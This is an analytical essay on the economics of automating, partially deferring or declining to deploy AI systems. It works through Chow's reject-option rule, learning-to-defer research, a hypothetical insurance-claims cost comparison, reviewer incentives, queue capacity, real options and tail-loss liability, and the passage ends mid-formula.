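# When an Organization Should Decline to Automate a Task: Error Costs, Review Costs and Tail Liability

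## The choice between automating, deferring and not deploying

Automating a task with AI means letting a system's output replace work that people would otherwise do. The organization that uses the system for the task is the deployer, whether or not it built the system, and it has to decide how much of the task to hand over, if any. For example, an AI system can check an insurer's small, routine claims against the policy and decide whether to pay. Under full automation, all of the system's decisions take effect without a person checking them first. Under partial deferral, the system settles some claims and refers the others to human examiners. Under non-deployment, examiners handle every claim without the system. For a task that nobody was doing before, non-deployment leaves the work undone.

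The oldest and best understood part of this choice is deciding when a machine should pass a single uncertain case to a person.

### Chow's rule

The standard answer comes from machines that read print. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, for devices that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques, and extended it in 1970 at IBM. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. An undetected misreading on a cheque is worse than a delay, so Chow gave the machine a reject option. It could give no answer on a doubtful character, which was then rescanned or read by a person.

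Applied to a claim, the argument is short. Let p be the probability that the system's decision on this claim is wrong, c_e the cost of an error and c_r the cost of a referral. If the decision stands, it costs p × c_e on average. If the claim goes to an examiner, it costs c_r, whatever p is. Referral is therefore cheaper whenever

p > c_r / c_e.

If a referral costs $2 and an error costs $40, a claim is worth referring when its chance of error exceeds 2/40, or 5%. A claim with a 2% chance of error has an expected loss of 80 cents, so the automated decision should stand. At 12% the expected loss is $4.80, which is more than the cost of a referral, so the claim should be referred.

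The decision depends on each claim's probability of error, p, rather than on the system's overall accuracy. Suppose the system gets 6% of claims wrong and gives no clue which. Every claim then has p = 6%, and the insurer should refer all of them, though 94 in 100 would have been right. If instead all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the claims, where the system is wrong 60% of the time, the insurer should refer only that tenth. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents in business. Knowing that an agent is right on 80% of cases is not enough to decide whether it is ready for use, because that depends on whether its deployer can find the wrong 20% and on what the checking costs.

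Referral also sends examiners claims that would have been decided correctly without them. Chow showed in 1970 that, along the best possible trade-off between errors and referrals, each further referral removes errors at a rate equal to the referral threshold. At a 5% threshold, the last hundred claims referred contain about five errors, and the other ninety-five needed no examiner. The insurer spends $200 on examiners for these hundred claims to avoid $200 of errors.

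Chow's formula also includes a cost for a correct decision, W_c, which makes the threshold (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c), where W_r and W_e are the costs of a rejection and an error. Suppose the system uses ten cents of computing on every claim, whether it decides the claim rightly, wrongly or refers it. W_c, W_e and W_r are then $0.10, $40.10 and $2.10, and the threshold is still 2/40, because any cost that falls on every case cancels. This is harmless when the insurer is sorting claims, but it is a serious omission when the insurer is deciding whether to have the system at all.

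### What the rule takes for granted

The p in the rule has to be the true chance of error. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual error rates, so that about 3% of the claims it marks as 3% likely to be wrong are wrong. If 8% of them are wrong, the insurer is letting through claims with an expected error cost of $3.20 each when a referral would have cost $2. Chow conceded in 1970 that designers seldom know the underlying probabilities completely. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class of answer does better.

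Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, note that the probability that a prediction is correct can be especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. They also point out that deciding when to defer doesn't require the exact probability. If a referral costs 20% as much as an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. They therefore train classifiers to learn only whether a case is above or below the threshold. This makes the problem much narrower, but a deployer still has to check that the classifier puts cases on the correct side.

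*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes models of this kind as assuming a constant cost of deferring. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) observe that a deployer may struggle to name that cost when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, such as an examiner's minutes and a family's wait for money it is owed. A deployer can instead set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or set the share of cases to answer and minimize the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to refer the cases whose expected loss is above a cut-off. The formulations differ only in how the cut-off is set.

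Sometimes staffing limits how many cases can be referred. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) studies a cap on the share of cases referred, for settings where nobody can price a referral but the people who handle referrals are the bottleneck. If the examiners can take 300 claims a day, the system sends them the 300 most doubtful. After a storm, claims with a 15% chance of error may go unexamined, each with an expected loss of $6, even though the nominal price of a referral is still $2. The real price is higher because every claim sent to an examiner now displaces another.

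A flat $2 also implies an examiner who gets every referred claim right. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes, models that descend from Chow's do not represent how well anyone deals with the cases passed on. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) adds the missing term by charging for the human's actual errors, and shows that the two approaches agree if the human's loss is constant, as it would be for an oracle. Suppose the examiner is wrong with probability q. Referral then costs c_r + q × c_e, and the test becomes

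p − q > c_r / c_e.

If the examiner errs on 3% of the doubtful claims, the threshold for referral rises from 5% to 8%. Referral is never worth paying for when the examiner makes more errors than the system.

The last condition on the errors is that they are independent and bounded. Linking errors widens the spread of losses but does not by itself change the average. If each of a thousand claims has a 1% chance of error and each error costs $40, the expected loss is ten errors and $400, whether the errors occur separately or one fault has a 1% chance of spoiling all thousand claims. With the single fault, however, the insurer has a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a thousand. A thousand wrongful denials from one fault would also probably cost more than $40 each, because they bring regulatory scrutiny, a lawsuit and a re-examination of old files, which a single wrong denial would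 not.

Errors can also cause further errors, which raises the average harm per action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simple model of this as a conceptual sketch, with no estimates behind it. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is c_r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa). If β is zero, the deployer minimizes cost by reviewing everything when h exceeds c_r and nothing otherwise. If β is above zero, reviewing some actions can reduce the total cost even when h is below c_r, because each additional unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the one before. In the model's worked example, h is a third of c_r, and the deployer leaves 78% of actions unreviewed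 and checks the rest. Comparing h with c_r alone would lead it to check none.

### Why rejecting every case differs from not deploying

Chow's rule also assumes that the organization already has the system. In the 1957 paper reprinted by Agrawala, Chow compares the best rule with the policy of rejecting everything and proves that the best rule never has the higher expected cost. This result is reassuring about thresholds, but it would be useless as a test of whether to deploy, because every system would pass, even one so poor that its best rule is to reject every case.

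Such a system would still cost money. The insurer has to build or license it, connect it to the claims database, test it and keep it running, while the examiners do as much work as before. Not deploying it avoids those fixed costs and the risk of a rare, very large loss from a fault in the system, but also gives up every saving. For each claim the system would have settled, the saving is c_r + (q − p) × c_e, which is the cost of the examiner's time plus or minus the difference in error costs. With p at 1% and q at 3%, that is $2.80. Deployment pays only if the total savings on the claims the system keeps exceed its fixed costs and its share of rare large losses. A system that rejects every case saves nothing, so it is worse than non-deployment by its full cost.

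Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model the choice to automate as a two-stage decision, solved backwards. The firm first works out how accurate a system it would want if it adopted one, and how much work people would keep. It then compares the cost of that best arrangement with the cost of using labour alone. Fixed costs, which in their model come mostly from assembling and maintaining an engineering team, can rule out adoption even where a little more accuracy would save more than it costs. When many firms share one system, each bears less of the fixed cost, so adoption is worthwhile more often. An insurer that rents its claims software benefits from this sharing, but it must still fit the software to its own policies and monitor the results.

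Deferring a case also differs from not deploying because knowing that the AI abstained can change a person's decision. Simulations of partial deferral usually assume that people decide referred cases as if no AI existed, so a system that deferred every case would be equivalent, for them, to no system. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found it false. Clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed more cases that needed treatment.

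Not deploying can also be the only option left after a fair search for an acceptable oversight policy. Chatrath and colleagues have the deployer set a reliability target and look for the cheapest policy that meets it, and their definition allows for the case where no policy under evaluation does. The deployer can also set a limit on rare losses, for instance by capping conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

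Few organizations seem to have a procedure for deciding early enough whether to automate. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, argue that the established governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, apply after an organization has committed to deploying. Their protocol, written at the Santander bank's AI lab, applies before that commitment. Automating a role must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. The organization then checks for costs that ordinary return-on-investment calculations omit: lost know-how, lost resilience, exposure to future regulation and lost public trust. Depending on the results, it automates the role, has AI act under human supervision, has AI assist a human who decides, or preserves the human role. The lab set the weights and cut-offs by internal consensus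 and tried them on stylized job profiles, so the scores prove little. The concern about know-how is harder to dismiss. If the insurer lets its examiners go, it loses the competent people on whom partial deferral depends, and q rises for whoever replaces them.

### Four costs, and people as the benchmark

The decision depends on four costs. Error cost is the ordinary loss from wrong decisions, including residual errors, which remain after a person has reviewed the case. Review cost is the time and money people spend checking or redoing the system's work. Tail cost comes from tail losses, which are rare, far larger than an ordinary error, and often caused by one fault that affects many cases. The part of this cost that the deployer itself must pay is its tail liability. Abstention cost is what the organization loses by not automating: labour, delay, backlog, and the human errors that the system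 would have avoided. To avoid double counting, an examiner's $2 belongs in each option's total only once, as a review cost when the system refers the claim and as an abstention cost when there is no system.

Cautious people tend to leave out abstention cost, because the existing staff's mistakes are familiar and nobody counts them as risk. But the examiners misread policies too, and more often when they are tired. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the two options symmetrically and holds that AI should replace labour on a task only if its cost plus a penalty for its risk is lower than labour's cost plus a penalty for labour's risk. A large enough gap in risk can cancel a clear advantage in price, and the formula does not determine which side is riskier.

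An AI should sometimes be compared with a human who has AI advice, not with an unaided human. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three arrangements: AI alone, a human alone, and a human with AI advice. It models humans who treat the advice as new evidence even where it repeats what they already knew. If this overlap is modest, the assisted human still does better than the unaided one, so the AI must outperform the unaided human by some margin before AI alone is the best arrangement. If the overlap is severe, AI alone is best as soon as it outperforms the unaided human.

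The size of these costs has to be measured, and the available evidence varies greatly in what it can show. A formal model can establish what follows from its assumptions but not what an error costs a particular insurer. Simulations and replays of saved outputs give error rates at each level of referral, often assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Controlled experiments test real people as reviewers, but on cases with known answers and usually without the boredom of a real job. Records of deployed systems include actual losses, though they over-represent failures that became public and rarely show what people would have done with the same cases. Legal and insurance documents establish who pays for a loss but contain little about how often losses happen. Surveys and interviews show how managers say they choose, which is weak evidence of whether they choose well.

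## Formal models of the deployment decision

A deployer can add the four costs into one yearly total for each option and compare the totals. For any option,

yearly cost = F + V × (c + e × c_e) + π × L

where F is the fixed cost of having the system, V the number of cases a year, c the labour and computing cost of a case, e the share of cases that end in an error, c_e the cost of an ordinary error, π the chance of a large loss in a given year, and L the size of that loss. Residual errors count towards e. The organization should decline to automate when people alone have the lowest total. Abstention cost needs no term of its own, because it is already in the total for people alone, and c can include a price for delay.

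### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and an ordinary error costs $200. Its examiners cost $12 a claim and err on 3%, so the expected cost is $12 + 3% × $200, or $18 a claim. Full automation costs 50 cents a claim for computing, plus $300,000 a year in fixed costs, and errs on 6% of claims. It also carries a 2% yearly chance of an extra $20 million loss, perhaps from a fault that denies thousands of valid claims before anyone notices. Together, these bring its expected cost to $19.50 a claim.

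Under partial deferral, the system reads every claim, settles the easier 70% with a 2% error rate and refers the other 30% to examiners. The referred claims are harder, so the examiners spend $15 of time on each and get 5% wrong. The fixed cost is $400,000, and the chance of the large loss is 1%, because examiners would catch some faults early. The total cost is $16.80 a claim.

| Yearly cost | People alone | Full automation | Partial deferral |
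|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $0 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Labour and computing | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Ordinary errors | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $580,000 |
| Expected large loss | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,800,000 | $1,950,000 | $1,680,000 |
| Per claim | $18.00 | $19.50 | $16.80 |

Partial deferral costs $120,000 a year less than using examiners alone, a saving of less than 7% of the total. Hardly any of this comes from better decisions, since partial deferral leaves 2,900 errors a year and examiners alone make 3,000. The saving comes from labour, so it is real only if the insurer can stop paying for the examiner time it no longer needs or put that time to equally valuable use. Examiner costs fall by $750,000 on paper, and the insurer has to realize at least 84% of that to come out ahead.

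The cost of an error affects how far to automate here, but not whether to automate at all. If errors cost nothing, partial deferral would still be $100,000 cheaper than using people alone. Full automation is the cheapest option when an error costs less than about $113, and partial deferral is cheapest above that.

Other changes would make people alone the cheapest option. Each of these is enough by itself:

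- Volume falls below about 77,000 claims a year, if the expected large loss shrinks in proportion. Each claim then contributes $5.20 towards the $400,000 fixed cost. If the large loss is the same at any volume, the break-even is about 83,000.
- The yearly chance of the large loss is above 1.6% instead of 1%.
- The examiners' error rate on referred claims rises by two points, from 5% to 7%.
- The system's error rate on the claims it keeps rises from 2% to just under 2.9%.

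Smaller changes can also use up the whole margin if they occur together, for example if the chance of the large loss is 1.3% and the error rate on referred claims is 6%.

An organization may also have limits that it won't trade against cost, and may find that no confidence threshold meets them all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) addresses this case by requiring the deployer to choose the threshold on one set of data, test it on another, and not relax it after seeing the test errors. Without the last rule, an organization that wants to automate could often find some threshold that would have passed. The paper is theoretical and leaves reviewers' actual performance to later studies.

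### Which cases to hand over

The example takes the 70/30 split as given. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, make the split itself the thing to choose. Let S be the cases that the algorithm handles alone and T the cases that people handle. Let g(x) be the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error on that case after k units of effort, where a unit might be some minutes of one doctor's time or the opinion of one more doctor. With B units of effort available in total, the problem is to choose S, T and the effort k_x on each case so as to

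minimize Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k_x) over T, subject to Σ k_x ≤ B.

Full automation is the solution in which T is empty, and in the absence of an algorithm S is empty.

An exact solution would need the human error on every case at every level of effort, so Raghu and colleagues use a shortcut. They divide the available effort equally among the n cases that go to people, and give each case a triage score,

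τ(x) = f(x, B/n) − g(x).

Each case's score is how much worse people would do on it than the algorithm, even with the extra time freed by automating other cases. The planner gives the algorithm the n cases with the highest scores, repeats this for different values of n, and keeps the value that produces the fewest errors. The planner may therefore give the algorithm only some of the cases even if it is better than people on average, and a few even if it is worse.

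This framework holds staffing constant and uses the freed time to improve accuracy, which suits a hospital better than the insurer. With 30% of claims going to people, each referred claim could receive more than three times the usual attention. But keeping all the examiners would add $750,000 to the cost of partial deferral. Even if they and the system made no errors, the total would be $1.85 million, more than the cost of using people alone.

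A planner may also regard a machine's error as worse than a human one. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight λ. They point out that even a very large λ doesn't rule out automation if the algorithm can identify a set of cases on which it makes no errors, because any weight times zero is zero. They found such a set in images of diabetic eye disease. However, the true error rate may be above zero even when no errors are observed. By a standard statistical rule, no errors in 1,000 test cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. If λ is 100, a 0.3% machine error rate counts as much as a 30% human error rate.

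The objective also leaves out fixed costs, delay and tail losses. Like Chow's rule, it can therefore help a deployer use a system well but can't show that the deployer should decline one.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking, but orders cases by the money that reviewing each one is expected to save. The cost of an error depends on which answer the system gave. Suppose an insurer loses $200 by paying a bad claim and $1,000 by denying a good one, and a perfect reviewer costs $15 per case. The insurer should then refer payments for review when the chance of error exceeds 7.5% and denials when it exceeds 1.5%, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. If the deployer first reviews the cases where review is expected to save the most, each further review is worth less than the last. A small shortage of reviewers therefore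 costs little, but the cost rises faster as the shortage grows.

### How accurate a system to build

Accuracy is also partly a choice, because a deployer can pay for more of it. In the model that Li and colleagues solve backwards, people alone cost w × t × Y, which is the wage times the time per decision times the number of decisions. With AI, the cost is

w × t × Y × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a, Y)

where δ is the share of the task that AI could technically do, r(a) the share of that labour it saves at accuracy a, and κ the cost of building and running a system that accurate. Li and colleagues argue that κ is convex, meaning that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. They base this on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing that go into it, which show diminishing returns.

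Suppose going from 90% to 95% accuracy costs $100,000 and saves $150,000 of labour, while going from 95% to 99% costs $600,000 and saves $120,000. The firm should stop at 95% and leave the remaining work to people. If each improvement up to the accuracy the task requires saves at least as much as it costs, full automation is best. If the labour savings never cover the fixed cost of development, the firm should use only people.

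This model assigns no cost to errors. It counts only labour savings, holds wages and output constant, and ignores any benefit from a system that outperforms people. On labour, computing and fixed costs alone, the insurer would pay $1.2 million for people, $900,000 for partial deferral and $350,000 for full automation, so full automation would be by far the cheapest. Li and colleagues avoid this conclusion by setting a required accuracy for each task. A system with a 6% error rate would not count as automating a task that requires an error rate of 3% or less. Because systems only pass or fail this requirement, the model is unsuitable for comparing two acceptable systems with different error rates, or for pricing a rare disaster.

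*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* assumes that the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill, in contrast to the convex costs in Li and colleagues' model. Banerjee and Singh present this as a premise of their model, not an empirical claim. From it they derive abrupt replacement of people once AI's risk-adjusted cost falls below theirs, although mixed organizations survive where people and AI carry different risks. Li and colleagues measure cost against accuracy on one task, while Banerjee and Singh measure it against level of skill, so both papers could be right about what they describe. A deployer can find out whether convexity matters for its own task by checking what another point of accuracy costs. If a rented general-purpose model already exceeds the required accuracy, the steep part of the cost curve is irrelevant and development cost is no longer a reason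 for partial automation. Testing remains expensive at high accuracy, though, because showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about ten times as many error-free test cases as showing that it is below 1%.

### What reviewers choose to do

Most of these models treat a reviewer's error rate as fixed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) treats it as the result of a choice. A worker either does a task by hand or gives it to an AI and decides how carefully to check the output. More checking finds more errors, but it takes more effort and has diminishing returns. The worker and the institution both weigh success and failure against effort, but the institution has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the effort.

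The worker's best choice is manual work, delegation with checking, or delegation without checking. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so it is highest when the worker delegates all of the work or none of it, and a small difference in ability can change which option is best.

The paper's default values show how this can harm the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts the worker's effort at 30% of its value. For a worker who is bad at checking and would spend 2 units of effort on the task, delegating without checking loses 1.4 units on average, because the chance of success falls by ten percentage points, but saves the 2 units of effort. The worker therefore delegates, even knowing the AI's success rate. The institution loses 2.6 units on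 average from the lower chance of success and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort.

Upgrading the AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose a faster worker who is poor at checking needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand, because delegating would lose the worker 1.4 units and save only 1. If the institution upgrades the AI to 70%, delegating loses the worker only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates, and the institution ends up 1 unit worse off than before. Better checking can have a similar effect over a short range. As the faster worker gets better at detecting errors, nothing changes until the worker switches from manual work to checked delegation. At that point the worker catches only about a third of the AI's errors, and the success rate drops from 75% to about 74%. Further improvement in checking reverses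 the loss.

Huang and colleagues test how much these results depend on their assumptions. If delegation becomes progressively more burdensome to the worker as the delegated share grows, the sudden switches become gradual, but the regions where the institution loses remain. Those regions grow when workers overestimate the AI and shrink when the institution pays workers for checks it can observe. Time limits can rule out manual work or thorough checking. The losses depend on the conflict of interest, however. If the worker and the institution value outcomes and effort identically, access to AI cannot reduce quality as the institution measures it, because the worker can always ignore the AI.

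The empirical support so far is slight. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to radiology data, using one clinician and 38 cases. The clinician was right on 44.7% of the cases alone and on 39.5% with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone was right on 36.8%. One would expect this pattern from the model, but the difference between the clinician's two results is only two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a mapping from data to parameters, not as a validation.

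Simulations show that reviewer quality can determine whether an organization should deploy a system. Chatrath and colleagues repeated their search for acceptable oversight policies under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds. Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies met their targets only by sending every case to review, which means not deploying the system. No policy that deployed the system reached a reliability above 77.5%.

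### Changing reliability and full queues

A system's error rate can also change after deployment, as the cases drift away from those it learned from. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, combine this with a limited number of reviewers. Their rule is to refer a case when

expected cost of a machine error ≥ review fee + shadow price of the queue.

The shadow price is the extra delay cost that one more case in the queue creates, now and later. It rises as the queue lengthens, so under the best policy the machine decides some cases that would be referred to a reviewer on a quiet day. When the system becomes less reliable, each automated case is riskier, which favours referral, but more referrals will also arrive, which makes reviewers' time scarcer. Wang and Rachev's proof that the deployer should then refer more cases relies on the assumption that the increase in immediate risk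 is the larger effect. They consider this typical where errors cost much more than delays, as in fraud or healthcare.

They also derive a capacity test. If the deployer limits the expected cost of automated errors, people must review some minimum share of cases at each level of system reliability. If this required work exceeds the reviewers' capacity on average over time, then under any referral rule either the queue grows indefinitely or the deployer breaks its own safety limit. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and its remaining examiners can handle 33,000. Normally 30% of claims need a person, but for a fifth of the time the system is unreliable and 60% do. The average is 36,000 claims a year, so the arrangement fails even though the examiners can keep up in normal times.

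Wang and Rachev call this a "Go/No-Go" criterion, but failing it doesn't necessarily mean the insurer should rely on people alone. An insurer that lacks examiners for 36,000 claims is even less able to handle 100,000 without the system. Failing the test counts against deployment mainly when the insurer still has its full staff and plans to cut it. Otherwise, the insurer can hire more examiners, turn work away or find a more reliable system.

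The paper's simulation of content moderation compares three policies. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a policy that responded to the queue, and 26.05 with one that responded to both queue and drift. Responding to drift lowered the average cost only slightly, but it cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. The comparison with the fixed threshold is less convincing, because that policy's average queue of only 0.22 cases means it can have referred few cases to reviewers, and its 41% rate of severe errors suggests the threshold was badly chosen. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each make 6. The structural results don't depend on these numbers, but they assume that reviewers never err and that the deployer knows at once when reliability drops. If the deployer finds out a month later, a month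 of bad decisions will already have gone through.

### Deciding now or later

The yearly comparison assumes that the insurer can reverse its decision without loss. But much of the cost of setting up a system is sunk, so the organization can't recover it by stopping. Waiting then has a value, which economists analyse as a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later.

Suppose an insurer would have to spend $1 million on integration and couldn't recover it. The system would save $200,000 in the first year. Later savings would total either $1.6 million or $400,000, with equal probability, and the insurer can find out which by waiting a year. Deploying now is worth $200,000 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the insurer waits, it will pay for integration only in the good case, where it gains $600,000, so waiting is worth $300,000 on average. Waiting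 is therefore better unless the first-year savings exceed $300,000.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds two features that matter for AI. Systems keep improving, and an organization can run a pilot, which costs money and yields no operating savings but teaches it how to use a later system. Today's systems have capability m, and next year's will have capability M. An organization that deploys now will have a system with capability m + ρ(M − m) next year, where ρ is the share of the improvement that its installed system can absorb without a new set-up cost. If ρ is low, that system will be little better than the one it bought.

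Faster progress can then be a reason to delay deployment. In Tewari's illustration, m is 1 and ρ is 0.2. When the expected value of M is 1.8, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. When it is 2.4, deploying rises only to 0.016, while the pilot rises to 0.726. The ranking reverses in both cases if the system is easy to upgrade. With M at 1.8, deploying becomes the best choice once ρ exceeds about 0.48. A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the expected value it adds to the later decision. Here it adds about 0.22, against an assumed cost of 0.12. A polished demonstration that teaches the organization nothing transferable would add almost no value.

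Greater uncertainty also increases how much a project must be worth before the firm should commit to it. In the continuous-time version of the model, with Tewari's discount rate of 10% and growth rate of 2.5%, a project whose value fluctuates by 20% a year must be worth about 1.9 times its set-up cost. If its value fluctuates by 40% a year, it must be worth about 2.9 times that cost.

These are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari discloses a position at an AI-focused investment firm that may hold affected investments. The model assumes that learning from a pilot is certain and that upgrading is free. It also assumes that waiting costs only the forgone savings, so waiting always does at least as well as refusing permanently. This last assumption is the most open to challenge. *The deferral trap*, a University of Maryland publication, accepts that AI systems can be opaque and dangerous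 in high-stakes uses but argues that restraint in adopting them also carries compounding risks. The option to wait loses value each year if competitors take customers in the meantime or the organization loses the skills it would need to adopt later. Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a cost from the value of waiting, which makes earlier deployment more attractive.

Investors seem to price AI as an option of this sort. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, share values rose at firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI. Borrowing costs at these firms also rose, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. They interpret this as the market valuing an option to restructure labour. The result is evidence about investors' expectations and does not show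 that any firm would have done better to wait.

### Learning whether the machine is better

All these calculations require error rates for both the system and the people. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) proves that an organization may never learn these rates, even when it already runs the system under supervision.

In one model, a supervisor decides case by case whether to act, for instance by ordering a biopsy. The supervisor has a personal judgement and the machine's recommendation, and learns the truth only after acting. Without a biopsy, nobody finds out whether there was a tumour. Similarly, an insurer seldom learns about fraud in the suspicious claims it didn't investigate. The supervisor therefore becomes more or less confident in the machine only through the cases that led to action.

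Suppose the machine is better than the supervisor, and the supervisor trusts it. Each correct alarm strengthens this trust and each false alarm weakens it. But part of the machine's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms, and the supervisor doesn't see the ones it avoids. If few cases need action, false alarms make up much of what the supervisor sees, and trust declines until the supervisor goes back to relying on personal judgement. The evidence then improves, because it includes cases where the supervisor acted and the machine had correctly advised against it. Trust recovers, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the machine is actually worse and many cases need action, the supervisor sees its many correct alarms but not its misses, and may permanently conclude that it is better.

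The online appendix gives the exact thresholds. Suppose a better machine would detect 90% of the cases that need action and raise false alarms on 10% of the rest, while a worse one would detect 70% and raise false alarms on 30%. The supervisor's own judgement falls in between. De Véricourt and Gurkan's formula then implies that the supervisor's confidence in the better machine fluctuates forever if fewer than about 33% of cases need action. With the worse machine, the supervisor can settle on the wrong belief if more than about 65% of cases need action.

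The supervisor in the model fails to learn the truth because of how they collect evidence, and this can be fixed. If people decide without the machine while someone records what it would have recommended, the supervisor does learn the truth in the long run. This supports running a system silently alongside the existing process before deploying it. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from the machine constantly instead of selectively.

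*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses experiments that show AI advice on some randomly chosen cases and withhold it on others. Such an experiment can measure how much the advice changes the quality of human decisions, even when some outcomes stay hidden, because the hidden part is the same on average in both groups and cancels when the groups are compared. It can only put bounds on how well the AI would have done alone, because the AI decided no cases by itself. An insurer could therefore run a good trial of assisted examiners and still not know whether full automation would be better.

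Existing records are harder to use than experiments. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers records in which a decision maker, such as a judge, determined which outcomes were observed. If the judge knew things missing from the algorithm's data, the records yield only a range for the algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, an analyst must assume that the recorded data account for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed.

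An organization can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of cases, regardless of what the system or the examiner decided. If the insurer re-examines 2,000 referred claims at $15 each, it spends $30,000, a quarter of the $120,000 margin, and can estimate a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect the two-point rise that would make partial deferral a mistake, provided the auditors can determine the right answer.

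### Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions

The case for partial deferral depends first on the system's ability to tell easy claims from hard ones. Because the system gets 6% of all claims wrong but only 2% of the easier ones, it would get about 15% of the referred claims wrong. Examiners get 5% of those wrong, and their fewer errors save about $21 per referred claim, more than the $15 of labour. If the system could not sort the claims and referred a random 30%, it would err on 6% of the claims it kept, and the total cost would rise to $20.30 a claim, more than either full automation or examiners alone.

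Models that justify a mixture of people and AI by the shape of a cost curve are more fragile than models that rely on differences in difficulty between cases. When costs are linear, the best answer is usually all or nothing, as in Huang and colleagues' main model. The argument for partial review in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* depends on errors spreading, and the argument for partial automation in Li and colleagues' model depends on accuracy becoming steadily more expensive. A deployer has to check that these conditions hold for its own task before relying on the result. Raghu and colleagues show that differences in difficulty justify a mixture even when costs are linear, and a deployer can measure those differences with a labelled sample.

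If the insurer's examiners have an error rate two percentage points higher than assumed, with or without the system, the cost of using people alone rises by $400,000 and the cost of partial deferral by only $120,000, which strengthens the case for automation. But examiner error counts against deployment when the system causes it, by making examiners less attentive or leaving them out of practice. Testing the examiners without the system, or the system without the examiners, therefore can't establish the 5% in the example.

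The large loss is the hardest input to defend. If its yearly chance is between 0.5% and 2%, partial deferral costs a total of $1.58 million to $1.88 million, which could be more or less than the $1.8 million cost of using people alone. An audit of a few thousand claims can't narrow that range, because an event with a 1% yearly chance will probably not occur during the audit or in the decade after it.

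## Rare large losses, liability and insurance

In the claims example, the yearly total for partial deferral includes $200,000 as the average cost of a 1-in-100 chance of losing $20 million. In any given year, the insurer will pay either nothing or the full $20 million. An average is a good guide to a cost that recurs thousands of times a year, such as a misread claim, but a poor guide to a loss that could bankrupt the firm the first time it happens. It also doesn't show that other people will bear whatever the firm cannot pay.

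### Why volume does not average out a shared fault

Large organizations usually rely on volume to make their losses predictable. Under full automation, the system in the example makes 6,000 ordinary errors a year at $200 each, for an average cost of $12 per claim. If the errors are independent, the average for a given year typically differs from $12 by about 15 cents. Doubling the number of claims reduces this to 11 cents.

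A software fault behaves differently, because every claim passes through the same system. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model this with a common failure that occurs with probability q. Let Y_id be the loss on one case in normal times and Y_sys the loss on one case during the common failure. As the number of cases grows, the variance of the average loss per case approaches

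q(1 − q) × (E[Y_sys] − E[Y_id])²

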